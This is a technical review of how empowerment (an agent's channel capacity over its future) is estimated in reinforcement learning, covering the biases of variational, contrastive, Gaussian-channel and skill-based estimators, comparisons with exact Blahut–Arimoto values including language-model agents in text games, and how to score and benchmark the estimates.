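Subtracting the second score from the first removes P(future), which is hard to estimate for text. The average difference is the mutual information between the action and the future, given the current observation, plus the average of C₁ − C₂. This average difference estimates effective empowerment because the actions come from the agent's own behaviour.

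Each score comes from maximising a lower bound, but the difference between the two scores can be above or below the true value. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C₁ − C₂ may leave a bias when K is finite or training is imperfect, and they expect both terms to vanish at the optimum as K grows. The loss does not ensure this. All K candidates share the same current observation and action, so adding any constant to all their scores leaves the loss unchanged, however large K is. Ryu and colleagues prove more generally that InfoNCE determines the ratio of probabilities only up to an arbitrary factor. They say this makes its scores unsuitable for inserting directly into the formula for mutual information.

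EELMA can therefore return a negative number, although mutual information is never negative. If the agent's actions have no effect and C₁ is on average 0.2 lower than C₂, the estimate is −0.2. The difference between C₁ and C₂ can also vary between observations and so distort the empowerment landscape, whereas a constant difference would preserve the ranking of states. The ceiling of log₂ K does not apply, because it limits the loss and EELMA's estimate is computed from the scores.

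Replacing the raw scores with the two InfoNCE bounds would remove the arbitrary constants, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. The bound that includes the action is for a larger quantity and usually underestimates it by more, so the difference would tend to be too low.

Ryu and colleagues offer a better repair by adding another possible answer to the task, that all K candidates are decoys. To predict when that answer is right, the model has to learn how likely each candidate is in absolute terms, not just relative to the others. This determines the previously arbitrary factor, and in their experiments it gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information.

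### Treating the world as a Gaussian channel

For robots and other physical systems, there is a way to keep the maximisation exact and simplify the world instead. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, model the outcome as

O = G(s) · A + noise,

where A lists the numbers that make up the action sequence, O is the resulting observation, and G(s) is a matrix that says how strongly each action moves each part of the outcome. A neural network learns G(s) from sampled transitions. When the observations are images, further networks compress the images and the actions into vectors for which the linear relation should hold.

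For this channel the capacity has a known solution. A standard matrix decomposition splits G(s) into independent directions with strengths gᵢ. If the noise has variance N in each direction and the agent has a total power P to distribute, where power means the variance of its actions, the capacity is

C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ² pᵢ / N), with Σ pᵢ = P.

The best allocation is pᵢ = w − N/gᵢ², or zero if that is negative, with the level w chosen so that the allocations sum to P. Engineers call this water-filling because power goes to the strongest directions first, as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor fills the deepest parts first. If N = 1 and the strengths are 2 and 1, half a unit of power all goes to the stronger direction. With one unit, 0.875 goes to the stronger direction and 0.125 to the weaker, for a capacity of 1.17 bits. Zhao and colleagues print the formula with gᵢ where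 the standard one has gᵢ², which would matter when comparing values in bits.

The result can be an unbiased estimate of empowerment, as they describe it, only if the world really is linear with Gaussian noise. In other worlds, even a perfectly learned matrix gives the capacity of a different channel, which can be too high or too low. An agent just short of a wall can take tiny steps towards it or away from it, so a linear approximation around standing still misses the wall and overestimates the agent's influence. If the agent is instead holding a stiff button that responds only to a firm push, small actions do nothing, and the same approximation gives zero. A matrix fitted to larger sampled actions averages over such effects but still cannot represent a sudden stop or a threshold.

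Researchers often have to assume the noise too, to keep the capacity finite. *C-STEP* (2026) shows that when the outcome is a single number, the assumed noise level contributes the same constant to the formula in every state. Halving the noise then adds one bit in every state and leaves the best state unchanged.

With several directions of control, the choice of noise can change even which state ranks as more empowered. Suppose one state has a single direction of strength 4, another has two directions of strength 2, and each state has one unit of power in total. At N = 1, the first state has higher empowerment, at 2.04 bits versus 1.58, but at N = 0.01 the second does, at 7.65 bits versus 5.32.

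Two 2026 methods build on this approach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives each agent its own channel and treats the other agents' actions as additional noise. The agents take turns at water-filling, each responding to the others' latest distributions, until none can gain by changing its own. The method assumes that the other agents draw their actions at random from these distributions. If their actions are in fact predictable, like those of the assistant that always presses the second light switch, an agent can allow for them, and the method will tend to understate that agent's influence.

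The older approach linearises the dynamics around doing nothing, which Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) consider reasonable for small controls. Their method, in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, linearises around a planned sequence of actions and searches for the plan with the highest value. For the stiff button, the search could find a plan that pushes firmly enough for small variations to matter. The value still describes only the neighbourhood of one plan, so it can miss options elsewhere, and the linear approximation can still fail to capture the effect of a nearby wall. Their objective also omits the term that subtracts the entropy of the noise. That term is constant, so omitting it doesn't change the controller's behaviour, but the value is no longer a capacity. They call for estimators that don't need the linear and Gaussian assumptions.

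### Searching for a set of skills

A skill is a way of behaving, such as going to the top-left corner, that the agent can select by a label z. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) defines the empowerment of a state as the maximum, over all sets of skills, of the mutual information between the label and the end state. A decoder predicts the label from the end state, which gives the same variational lower bound as before, with z in place of the actions. The estimator has to learn what each skill does and how often to use it, and these choices together serve as the source distribution.

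An incomplete set of skills lowers the value. From the centre of the dry room, an agent can reach 13 cells in two steps. Ten skills that lead to ten different cells give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even with a perfect decoder. Extra skills that lead to the same ten cells add nothing.

Finding the missing skills is hard partly because the decoder scores each change to the skillset. Many earlier methods train one decoder on the current skillset. If a change sends a skill somewhere new, the decoder has not been trained on that destination and may score an improvement as a loss. Skillset Empowerment, an earlier algorithm by Levy and colleagues, trains the decoder for each candidate skillset. This gives a tighter bound, but the algorithm needs a simulator to try thousands of slightly different skillsets.

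Latent-Predictive Empowerment replaces the simulator with a smaller model that maps an action sequence to a compressed version of its outcome. The training score rises when different skills have different compressed outcomes, and falls when the model separates two sequences that end in the same state. Levy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the same set of skills maximizes both this score and the original mutual information. But each skill's actions are fixed in advance, so the method can miss much of the influence an agent can have over long horizons in a random environment.

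Their experiments show how many skills a failed search can miss. In one world, the agent can carry an object, but after every action it jumps to the corresponding point in one of four rooms, chosen at random. Skillset Empowerment found 8.7 nats of skills with a perfect simulator (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the new method found 8.6 without one. When Skillset Empowerment had to learn its own simulator, it found 1.8 nats, or about six distinguishable skills, compared with about 5,400 for the new method.

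The set can be incomplete even with a perfect simulator. In the version without an object, Skillset Empowerment averaged 5.1 nats and the new method 6.5. Both figures are variational lower bounds, so apart from sampling error, Skillset Empowerment's fell short of the true value by at least 1.4 nats, or about two bits. Part of such a gap may come from the decoder, which in Levy and colleagues' work has a single bell-shaped peak. If two very different labels lead to the same state, the decoder has to spread its probability over everything between them.

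### Which way each estimator errs

The directions of error given below are for averages over fresh data. A single estimate from a finite sample can also be too high or too low by chance.

| Estimator | Quantity targeted | Direction of error | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational bound with a decoder | Potential empowerment | Too low | Suboptimal source, imperfect decoder |
| Mohamed and Rezende's read-out | Potential empowerment, open loop | Either | Regression error, β other than 1 |
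| Karl and colleagues' bound | Potential empowerment in a model of the world | Too low for the model, either way for the world | Errors in the learned dynamics |
| InfoNCE | Mutual information under given behaviour | Too low | Ceiling of log₂ K, decoys that match the real future |
| EELMA | Effective empowerment | Either, including negative values | Constants that training leaves undetermined |
| Zhao and colleagues' Gaussian channel | Capacity of a linear channel with assumed noise | Either | Walls, thresholds and other non-linear effects |
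| Chung and colleagues' planned version | The same, near the best plan found | Either | Linearisation, options far from the plan |
| Levy and colleagues' skill sets | Potential empowerment, over skills | Too low | Missing or overlapping skills, imperfect decoder |

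## What have comparisons with exact values found?

Few researchers have compared a learned estimator with exact empowerment state by state and in bits. The best-known comparison, from 2015, covers three small room layouts. Later work on language-model agents compares its estimates with a different quantity, and studies of simulated physical systems mostly compare the shapes of empowerment landscapes. The estimators usually identify correctly where empowerment is high and low, but their values in bits are less reliable.

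### Rooms seen as images

Mohamed and Rezende tested their variational estimator in static rooms with at most 400 states. The agent had five actions and a horizon of five, which gives 3,125 action sequences. The estimator's only input was a 20 × 20 pixel image of the room, while Blahut–Arimoto computed the exact values by enumeration. They mapped empowerment with both methods in three environments. Both maps peaked at the centre of the large room, at the centre of the cross-shaped room, and near both doors in the two-room world.

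They argue that the location of the maximum is what matters for choosing actions. But an agent that always steps to the best neighbouring cell also needs the estimates to rank its neighbours correctly, and a heat map shows that ranking only roughly. For the two-room world, they also report a correlation of 1.00 between estimated and exact values and an R² of 0.90.

These two figures do not fit together in the usual way. When R² describes a fitted straight line, it equals the square of the correlation. A correlation that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so its square is at least 0.99. The R² of 0.90 therefore probably measures how far the estimates are from equality with the exact values:

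R² = 1 − Σ (estimate − exact)² / Σ (exact − average exact)².

If so, the estimates are an almost perfectly linear function of the exact values, but with a constant offset, a wrong scale, or both. This is an inference from the two numbers, which are not enough to tell whether the estimates were too high or too low.

Quite different errors can give the same R². In an empty 20 × 20 room, the exact five-step values range from 4.39 to 5.93 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.35 bits. An estimator that was off by a constant 0.11 bits, which is small compared with these values, would have an R² of 0.90. So would an estimator that got the average right but made all differences between cells about 32% too large or too small. It would put the difference between a corner and the middle at 2.03 or 1.05 bits, when the true difference is 1.54 bits.

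The inverse temperature β in their method is one possible cause. With a perfect decoder and moves that always work, a β of 1.02 would lower every value by 2%, enough to reduce R² to about 0.90 in the empty room. Failure to find the best source distribution is a less likely cause. A uniform source gives 5.07 bits in the middle of an open room, where the capacity is 5.93 bits, and an error that large would reduce R² to far below 0.90.

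Mohamed and Rezende also mapped their empowerment estimates across rooms with boxes. The estimates were low around a box that could not move, high around one that could, and highest around a row of four movable boxes. This matches the pattern described in Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction to the field, but Mohamed and Rezende did not compare values in bits.

Exact values could have been computed for these maps. In a 400-cell room, a map with one box in a fixed starting position has at most 399 starting states. Running all 3,125 five-step sequences from each takes about 1.25 million simulations. A map with four boxes has at most 396 starting states, so it needs slightly fewer. If the moves are deterministic, counting the distinct end states reached from each starting state then gives its exact value.

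### Language-model agents in text games

Song and colleagues tested EELMA, their contrastive estimator, on two games that language models played through text. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, GPT-4o-mini tried to reach a random goal cell. The gridworld had three versions: immovable boxes enclosed the agent, immovable boxes left a route open, or movable boxes enclosed the agent. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods, a puzzle with 81 configurations. The researchers recorded 800 runs.

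The reference is effective empowerment, calculated as the mutual information between action and later state from counts of how often each action in each state led to each later state. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and the agent behaves as usual in between. The test therefore concerns the influence of the agent's actual next action rather than the maximum influence available, so the reference does not use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

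Across the three gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi, the rank correlation between EELMA and the reference was between 0.80 and 0.94. They also had a language model rewrite the game states in varied words, so that one position might have many descriptions. The root-mean-square errors per state, in bits, were:

| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed-format text | 0.056 | 0.158 |
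| EELMA, paraphrased text | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Counting, paraphrased text | 0.302 | 0.438 |

Counting fails on paraphrased text because it treats each new description as a new state. If a description occurs only once, the data contain only one action from that "state", and an action that never varies has no mutual information with any other variable, so the estimate falls towards zero. In the gridworld, the estimate averaged 0.011 bits, compared with 0.134 for the reference. Plug-in estimates usually have the opposite, upward bias.

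EELMA's errors are small in bits but large relative to the reference values. In the gridworld, the error of 0.056 bits is about 40% of the average reference value. In the Tower of Hanoi, the error of 0.158 bits is more than half the average of 0.295 bits. With fixed-format text, EELMA's average estimate was 11% too high in the gridworld and 24% too low in the Tower of Hanoi. An estimator can thus rank states fairly well while its values are off by a large fraction, too high in one environment and too low in another.

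Some comparisons between agents made with EELMA depend on differences about as large as its measured errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, giving the agent a memory of its three previous steps raised estimated empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits, while EELMA's average there was wrong by 0.07 bits. The error would not affect the difference if it were the same for both agents, but the test does not establish that it is. In the gridworld, removing step-by-step reasoning lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, a change much larger than the errors measured there.

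The result for paraphrased Hanoi text is doubtful. The table gives a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits, slightly lower than for fixed-format text. This contradicts an appendix, where Song and colleagues say that performance degrades substantially on the paraphrased text. The appendix also gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits, against a reference average of 0.295. If all three figures cover the same states with the same weights, the error must be at least 0.27 bits, the difference between the two averages. The table and appendix may weight the states differently or come from different runs. The gridworld figures have no such conflict.

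The estimator's error, measured against exact values, also depends on the language model that turns text into vectors. On the paraphrased gridworld, three small pretrained models gave errors from 0.034 to 0.054 bits, and the smallest did best. In a separate test, leaving the model unchanged gave an error of 0.107 bits, and training a small set of added weights reduced it to 0.056. Training the last two layers or the whole model made the estimator collapse. Without exact values, a researcher would notice a collapse but might not notice that the error had doubled.

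They also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate empowerment from a written definition and a summary of the observed transitions. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times higher than the reference values, and they conclude that the model's estimates conflate varied outcomes with control. However, the prompt set a scale of 0 to 10 and gave 3.25 and 4.80 as examples of good scores, while the average reference values were below 0.3 bits. Much of the overestimate may come from this difference in scale.

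### What the text-game reference leaves out

The agent's hidden goal may inflate both EELMA's estimate and its reference. The gridworld observations list the positions of the agent and the boxes but not the goal. Suppose an agent always begins by pushing against a box that won't move, using one on its right if it wants to go right and one above it if it wants to go up. The push changes nothing, but it reveals the goal and so helps predict where the agent will be later. Both the count-based reference and an accurate EELMA estimate would measure the push as influence, so agreement between them cannot reveal the problem.

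The movable boxes also make the counts sparse. Four interchangeable boxes and an agent can occupy a 5 × 5 grid in 265,650 ways. Not all of these are reachable from a given start, but 800 runs can visit only a small share, and many visited states will have few counts. The published gridworld maps average the values at each agent position, which hides differences between box arrangements.

Song and colleagues used Blahut–Arimoto for another purpose, to plot the maximum empowerment beside the effective empowerment of language-model agents. The agents played 4 × 4 gridworlds with four to seven boxes and the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks. As the games became more complex, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to the maximum, and their rewards also fell. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that language models lose control as a task grows, even when its rules stay the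 same.

The plotted maximum is itself an estimate. According to the appendix, a program for the Tower of Hanoi sampled trajectories, estimated the transition probabilities from them, and ran Blahut–Arimoto until the mutual information changed by less than 10⁻⁶ bits. Because of the plug-in bias, part of the widening gap could come from the estimated maximum rather than from the agents. Taking the transition probabilities from the game's simple rules would settle this.

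### Pendulums and balls in boxes

In continuous systems the reference is usually an approximation, because no generally applicable algorithm computes capacity there, as Salge and colleagues note. Zhao and colleagues compared their Gaussian-channel estimator with the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Karl and colleagues, and with two methods designed for learning skills. In one test system, a ball in a box, all five estimators gave high values in the middle and low values near the walls, the pattern known from gridworlds.

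The other system was a pendulum with a motor. Zhao and colleagues compared the estimators with a landscape derived from the equations of motion, which peaks at the upright position. Only their own estimator and Karl and colleagues' produced a similar landscape. When the input was a pair of 64 × 64 images instead of the angle and speed, Zhao and colleagues' estimator still came close to the derived landscape, but Mohamed and Rezende's method did not give the upright position a high value. That method had matched the exact landscape from 20 × 20 images of static rooms, so its success there did not carry over even to a moving system as simple as a pendulum.

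In the pendulum comparison, the estimators' outputs were on different scales, so Zhao and colleagues normalised each map and compared the maps by eye, not by their values in bits. They measured stability separately, as the spread of the average value over ten training runs relative to its size, and found that their own estimator was the most stable. Low spread shows that an estimator's results are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

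A good empowerment map did not guarantee good control. Zhao and colleagues used three methods to train agents to seek high empowerment, and all three kept a ball near the centre of its box. Only Zhao and colleagues' own method consistently balanced a pendulum, even though Karl and colleagues' method had produced a similar map.

The reference also favours their method. It treats the pendulum as a linear channel with Gaussian noise, which is the form their estimator learns. A match shows that the estimator learned the right matrix, but not that a linear channel describes the pendulum well. The derivation covers three time steps of length Δ and gives the matrix

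G = [ 2Δ, Δ, 0 ; 1 + κ cos φ, 1, 1 ], with κ = gΔ²/l.

The first row shows how the three pushes affect the final angle, and the second shows how they affect the final speed. Here g is gravity, l is the pendulum's length, and φ is the pendulum's angle from upright two steps later if nobody pushes it. Only one of the six entries depends on the state, so all the variation in the reference landscape comes from cos φ.

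Even the location of the peak depends on the power limit on the agent's actions. With g/l = 10 per second squared, steps of 0.2 seconds, a noise variance of 1 and a total power of 1, the capacity is 1.18 bits for a pendulum at rest upright and 0.89 bits for one hanging at rest. Raising the power to 100 reverses the order, with 4.79 bits upright and 4.85 hanging. The order reverses for the same reason that the noise level can change a ranking. Extra power brings a second direction of control into use, and the two directions together give slightly more capacity when the pendulum hangs.

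Salge, Glackin and Polani report the same reversal in their pendulum study. As they raised the power, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the lower resting position, and an empowerment-driven controller left the pendulum hanging there. They suggest that a strong motor makes clever positioning unnecessary. They also question whether a limit on average power suits a robot, whose motors usually have a fixed minimum and maximum. Unless an estimator and its reference use the same limit, they may give different best states even when both are accurate.

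### Blahut–Arimoto with sampled outcomes

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) used a sampled version of Blahut–Arimoto in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. In their simulations, each action sequence leads to a normally distributed result. The program draws 200 results per sequence and evaluates each one under every sequence, so the work grows with the square of the number of sequences. Five actions and three steps give 125 sequences, which require about 3.1 million evaluations per state.

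The sampling error was large enough to affect behaviour. Jung and colleagues used empowerment to balance a simulated bicycle from many starting positions. From an upright position, the controller recovered when the bicycle was tipping at 20 degrees per second to one side, but not to the other. The simulated bicycle is symmetric, so at least one result had to be wrong. When the experiment was repeated with more samples, the controller recovered on both sides. Symmetry can reveal an error where no exact value exists, unless the error affects both sides equally.

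The researcher again chooses the amount of noise. If it is too small, every sequence has a distinct result and every state scores close to the maximum, which for 125 sequences is log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits. If it is too large, the results overlap and the differences between states disappear. Jung and colleagues set the noise by trial and error for each system.

Salge, Glackin and Polani compared Jung and colleagues' sampled method with a much faster linear approximation on the pendulum. They plotted the pendulum's path under each controller, which tests behaviour rather than empowerment values. The linear method becomes less accurate as the time step grows, and it blurs sudden gains in control, such as when an agent gets close enough to push a box. They note that all of Jung and colleagues' calculations had to run offline, which rules out the sampled method for controlling a robot.

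Dividing a continuous world into bins, so that ordinary Blahut–Arimoto applies, can make positions appear to differ in empowerment when they do not. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe an agent on a line that moves 0.2 units at a time, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it seems to have one bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it seems to have none. An estimator that correctly gave both positions the same value would look wrong when compared with the binned values.

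Jung and colleagues also give a fully discrete example that shows what happens when an estimator skips the maximisation. The world has three states and two actions, and one of the states is a trap. They computed the mutual information for a uniform source and the capacity at horizons from one to five. Converted to bits, their figures are:

| Horizon | First state, uniform source | First state, capacity | Second state, uniform source | Second state, capacity |
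|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

At one step, the uniform source loses almost nothing. At five steps, it loses more than half of the first state's value and about four fifths of the second's, because more of the possible sequences end in the trap. An estimator that never learned a better source would therefore pass a test in this world at one step but fail at five.

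When the dynamics were unknown, Jung and colleagues learned them with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts both an average outcome and its uncertainty. They predicted several steps ahead by feeding each predicted average into the next prediction and ignoring the accumulated uncertainty. They acknowledge that this understates the spread of outcomes, but consider the error negligible at three to five steps. Over longer horizons, it would tend to make action sequences look more distinguishable than they are and so raise the empowerment estimate. Their main comparison was with optimal control, and the two methods swung a pendulum up in nearly the same way, but this doesn't measure how accurate the empowerment values were.

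### Recurring errors and untested conditions

Errors of scale and offset recur across these studies. They probably explain Mohamed and Rezende's R², they are large relative to EELMA's values, and normalised maps would hide them in the pendulum tests. Errors also arise repeatedly from how an estimator represents its input, as with the pendulum images and possibly the paraphrased Hanoi text. Neither kind of error has a consistent direction, so a standard correction cannot remove it.

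The conditions of the tests also overlap a good deal:

| Comparison | Horizon | Source of randomness | Movable objects | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and Rezende, static rooms | 5 steps | None described | No | Blahut–Arimoto capacity |
| Mohamed and Rezende, rooms with boxes | 5 steps | None described | Yes | Known pattern, no values |
| Song and colleagues, gridworld | Random | The agent's behaviour and the timing | In one of three versions | Counts under the agent's behaviour |
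| Song and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | Random | The agent's behaviour and the timing | Yes, the disks | Counts under the agent's behaviour |
| Zhao and colleagues, pendulum | 3 steps in the reference | Assumed Gaussian noise | No | Linear channel |

None of these comparisons tests a learned estimator against exact capacity in a world where the agent's actions sometimes fail. This is a serious gap because in a deterministic world, computing capacity only requires counting end states. Levy and colleagues trained their skill-learning method in very noisy worlds, some with movable objects, but they scored it with a variational lower bound, which does not measure how many skills the method missed.

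These studies also compare learned estimates with exact capacity only at short horizons, the longest being five steps. None uses closed-loop capacity as its reference. EELMA's measure allows the agent to react after its first action, but it is calculated only for the agent's usual behaviour.

Some exact values suitable for testing estimators already exist. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses Blahut–Arimoto to compute empowerment in a gridworld where the agent sometimes veers to the left or right of its intended direction. It uses the values as a signal for training agents, not to test an estimator.

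Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi has 500 states and six actions, and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The values shown range from 2.24 to 3.97 bits. They rise near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger is in the car. The three-step transition tables for all states have 54 million entries, most of them zero, so an ordinary computer can calculate exact empowerment for every state, even with random moves and a passenger to carry.

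## How should agreement with the exact value be scored?

Even with an exact value for every state, a researcher has to decide what counts as agreement. The published comparisons use different scores, and an estimator can get a perfect result on one and do badly on another.

### Five scores in one room

In the dry 5 × 5 room at a horizon of two, the exact values range from 2.58 bits in the corners to 3.70 in the centre, with an average of 3.16. The table compares four invented estimators with these values. The root-mean-square (RMS) error, in bits, is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimated and exact values. Correlation measures how closely the estimates follow a straight line when plotted against the exact values, and rank correlation compares only the order of the cells. The last column gives the exact empowerment lost by acting on the estimate, which is the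 exact value of the best cell minus that of the cell the estimator ranks highest.

| Estimator | RMS error | Correlation | Rank correlation | Correct best cell | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every value | 1.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | 0 |
| Uses a uniform source | 0.29 | 0.997 | 1.00 | Yes | 0 |
| Exact except in two cells | 0.017 | 0.999 | 0.997 | No | 0.12 |
| Gives every cell the room's average | 0.34 | Undefined | Undefined | By chance | 0.54 on average |

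The estimator that halves every value correlates perfectly with the exact values, but each estimate is too low by half. An inverse temperature of 2 in the variational method would have this effect. An agent that only needs to find the best cell can use this estimator without loss, but anyone who reads its 1.85 bits at the centre as the amount of control underestimates it by half.

The third estimator is wrong only at the centre, where it is 0.06 bits too low, and in the cell below, where it is 0.06 bits too high. The exact values there are 3.70 and 3.58 bits, so these errors reverse the order. An agent that always steps to the neighbour with the highest estimate would end up just below the centre from anywhere in the room. It would lose 0.12 bits, or one reachable cell out of 13. The estimator fails completely if it is scored on whether it picks the best cell, but only slightly if it is scored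 on bits lost.

The RMS error also needs a baseline. The estimator that returns the average everywhere has learned nothing about position, yet its error of 0.34 bits is only slightly worse than the uniform source's 0.29. Splitting the error helps here:

(RMS error)² = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)².

The uniform source underestimates the exact value by 0.27 bits on average, with a spread of 0.11 bits. The constant estimator has an average error of zero, so all of its error is spread. Neither correlation shows the uniform source's average error or that it exaggerates differences between cells by about 30%.

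Rank correlation can also understate agreement when many states tie. At a horizon of seven, the four corners of the room have an empowerment of log₂ 24 bits and the other 21 cells have log₂ 25. An estimator with random errors of a thousandth of a bit puts the tied cells in an arbitrary order, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.64 even though its ordinary correlation stays close to 1.

### Matching the score to the use

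For choosing actions, the most relevant score is how much exact empowerment the agent loses by following the estimator. A researcher can compute this in every state by comparing the exact empowerment of the best neighbour with that of the neighbour the estimator ranks highest. An error shared equally by all the neighbours doesn't affect the score.

Comparing agents requires accurate differences between their average values, so the right test is to compute exact effective values for several agents of different ability and score how closely the estimated differences between agents match the exact ones.

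Repeated training runs can partly substitute for comparison with the exact value. Song and colleagues trained their estimator three times on records of language models using a copy of the Reddit discussion site. The estimates averaged 0.71 bits for GPT-4o, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for o3. The estimates for GPT-4o-mini had a standard deviation of 0.05 bits between runs, so its lead of 0.03 over o3 is weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-4o's lead is much larger than this variation, but repeated runs cannot reveal a bias that they all share.

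Whether an estimate crosses a threshold depends on its absolute value, so the useful score is the number of false alarms and misses. Suppose an alarm should sound when empowerment falls below 2.9 bits. Only the room's four corners are below that level. The uniform-source estimator would sound the alarm in all 16 cells along the walls, despite its perfect rank correlation. The estimator that halves every value would sound it in every cell.

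The zero point matters too. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find and type a password, and they propose using jumps in estimated empowerment to detect such moments. Their estimates for failed login attempts averaged −0.09 bits per run. Empowerment can't be negative, so apart from sampling error, that average is at least 0.09 bits too low.

### Worlds that isolate one kind of error

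A good diagnostic world changes one thing that makes estimation harder and leaves the exact value unchanged or easy to calculate. Whether the estimate rises or falls then helps identify the cause of the error.

One test of the source uses an agent with 64 buttons. Three of them lead to three different rooms, and the other 61 leave the agent where it is. The buttons stand for action sequences, most of which have the same result. Empowerment is 2 bits because the agent can choose among four outcomes, but a uniform source gives 0.35 bits. With 1,021 useless buttons, the exact value is still 2 bits and the uniform source gives 0.03 bits. The decoder has almost nothing to learn in this world, so if an estimate falls as useless buttons are added, the source is the likely cause.

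The decoder can be tested in a world where the best source is obvious. An agent has four moves, each of which reaches its intended destination 80% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to one of the other three at random. By symmetry the uniform source is optimal, and the exact value is 0.96 bits. A decoder that ignores the noise and always gives 99% probability to the move that matches the destination produces a bound of 0.34 bits, even though it guesses the right move as often as a perfect decoder does. Accuracy at guessing actions is therefore a poor substitute for the bound.

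In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee (2024) use noise in a similar way to set exact values for real images. They pair two pictures of handwritten digits that share only a class, such as 0 or 1. If both classes are equally likely, the pictures share one bit of information. Switching the class of the second picture with probability β reduces this to 1 − H(β) bits, where H(β) is the entropy of the switch. Switching 11% of the time leaves half a bit.

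They also place unrelated photographs behind the digits, which makes the images more varied without changing the true value. Similarly, adding ten lamps that flicker at random to a gridworld room turns its 25 states into 25,600 but leaves the agent's empowerment unchanged, so the small table still gives the exact value. An estimate that changes when the lamps are added is responding to features the agent cannot affect. The flicker must be independent of everything else, because a lamp that lights up whenever the floor slips can raise the true value, just as recording the room did in the earlier example of buttons without effect.

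Paraphrasing the observations leaves the exact value unchanged as long as no description can refer to two states. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding theorem for continuous one-to-one changes of variables. If two states share a description, some information is lost, and a lower estimate may be correct. A test with paraphrases should therefore check for shared descriptions before attributing a low estimate to estimator error.

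Two rooms that differ only in wall color can test the effect of rare visits. The agent starts 99% of its runs in the white room and 1% in the blue one. The exact values match cell for cell, so a consistent difference between the estimates comes from the amount of data. If the estimates are perfect in the white room and wrong by one bit in the blue one, the RMS error is 0.1 bits when cells are weighted by visits and 0.71 bits when they count equally.

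Rare behaviour causes a related problem even in a familiar state. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "Rare Event Channel" in which one outcome dominates. For example, an agent that does nothing 99% of the time, and otherwise travels to one of 1,024 places at random, has an effective empowerment of 0.18 bits. Each step spent doing nothing contributes 0.014 bits, and each journey contributes 16.6. A sample of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no journey, and even an estimator with perfect knowledge of the probabilities would then report 0.014 bits. Foresti and colleagues found that in practice estimators tend to miss the rare part, so they underestimate the value in addition to varying randomly.

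### Swapping exact parts for learned ones

When an estimator fails in a small world, the researcher can replace its parts one at a time. The earlier example from the centre of the dry room combined a uniform source with a decoder that spread 10% of its probability over all 25 action sequences. The four possible combinations give:

| | Learned decoder | Exact decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Learned source | 3.40 bits | 3.54 bits |
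| Exact source | 3.56 bits | 3.70 bits |

Each replacement recovers about half of the missing 0.30 bits, so both parts need work.

Replacing the learned decoder with the exact one never lowers the bound, and it gives the true mutual information for the learned source. Replacing the learned source with the exact one can lower the bound, because the right decoder depends on the source. In the "stay" and "go" example, a perfect decoder for the uniform source gives 0.311 bits. Using that decoder with the optimal source lowers the bound to 0.303, even though the capacity is 0.322. A researcher who compared only these two bounds would wrongly conclude that the optimal source was worse. Retraining the decoder on actions from the new source avoids this mistake.

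The same method works for other parts of an estimator:

| Learned part | Exact replacement | What an improvement points to |
|---|---|---|
| Vector made from an image or text | The state's number | Poor representation |
| Model of the dynamics | The transition table | Wrong predictions about the world |
| Network that reads out the value | The bound averaged over all transitions | Faulty read-out |
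| Recorded data | Fresh samples, equally many from each state | Too few samples of some states |

A useful first test is an estimator built entirely from exact components. If its result differs from the Blahut–Arimoto value, the two programs probably use different definitions or units, and training will not remove the difference.

### Benchmarks for mutual information

Researchers who study mutual information outside reinforcement learning have built much larger test suites than those for empowerment. Czyż and colleagues created 40 tasks from normal and heavier-tailed Student distributions and stretched, twisted or bent the variables in ways that preserve the true mutual information. They ran nine estimators on ten samples of 10,000 points per task.

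They concluded that tests on normal distributions alone make estimators look too good. A simple method that assumes normality did best on those tests, much as the linear pendulum reference favours an estimator that assumes a linear channel. KSG, a popular method based on distances between neighbouring points, recovered about 70% of the true value when each side had five variables and only two pairs interacted, but only 10% when each side had 25. The irrelevant variables affected the neural estimators much less. These were accurate up to about 5 nats on normal data, but became inaccurate at 2 nats after a spiral transformation that left the true value unchanged.

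That failure may be partly due to small networks. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reran the suite and got substantially better results on spirals after widening the network's layers from 16 units to 256. It also scored the estimates on held-out samples and added error bars and a warning for unreliable fits. However, Lee and Rhee found that a larger network does not guarantee better accuracy, so the result may hold only for transformations like the spiral.

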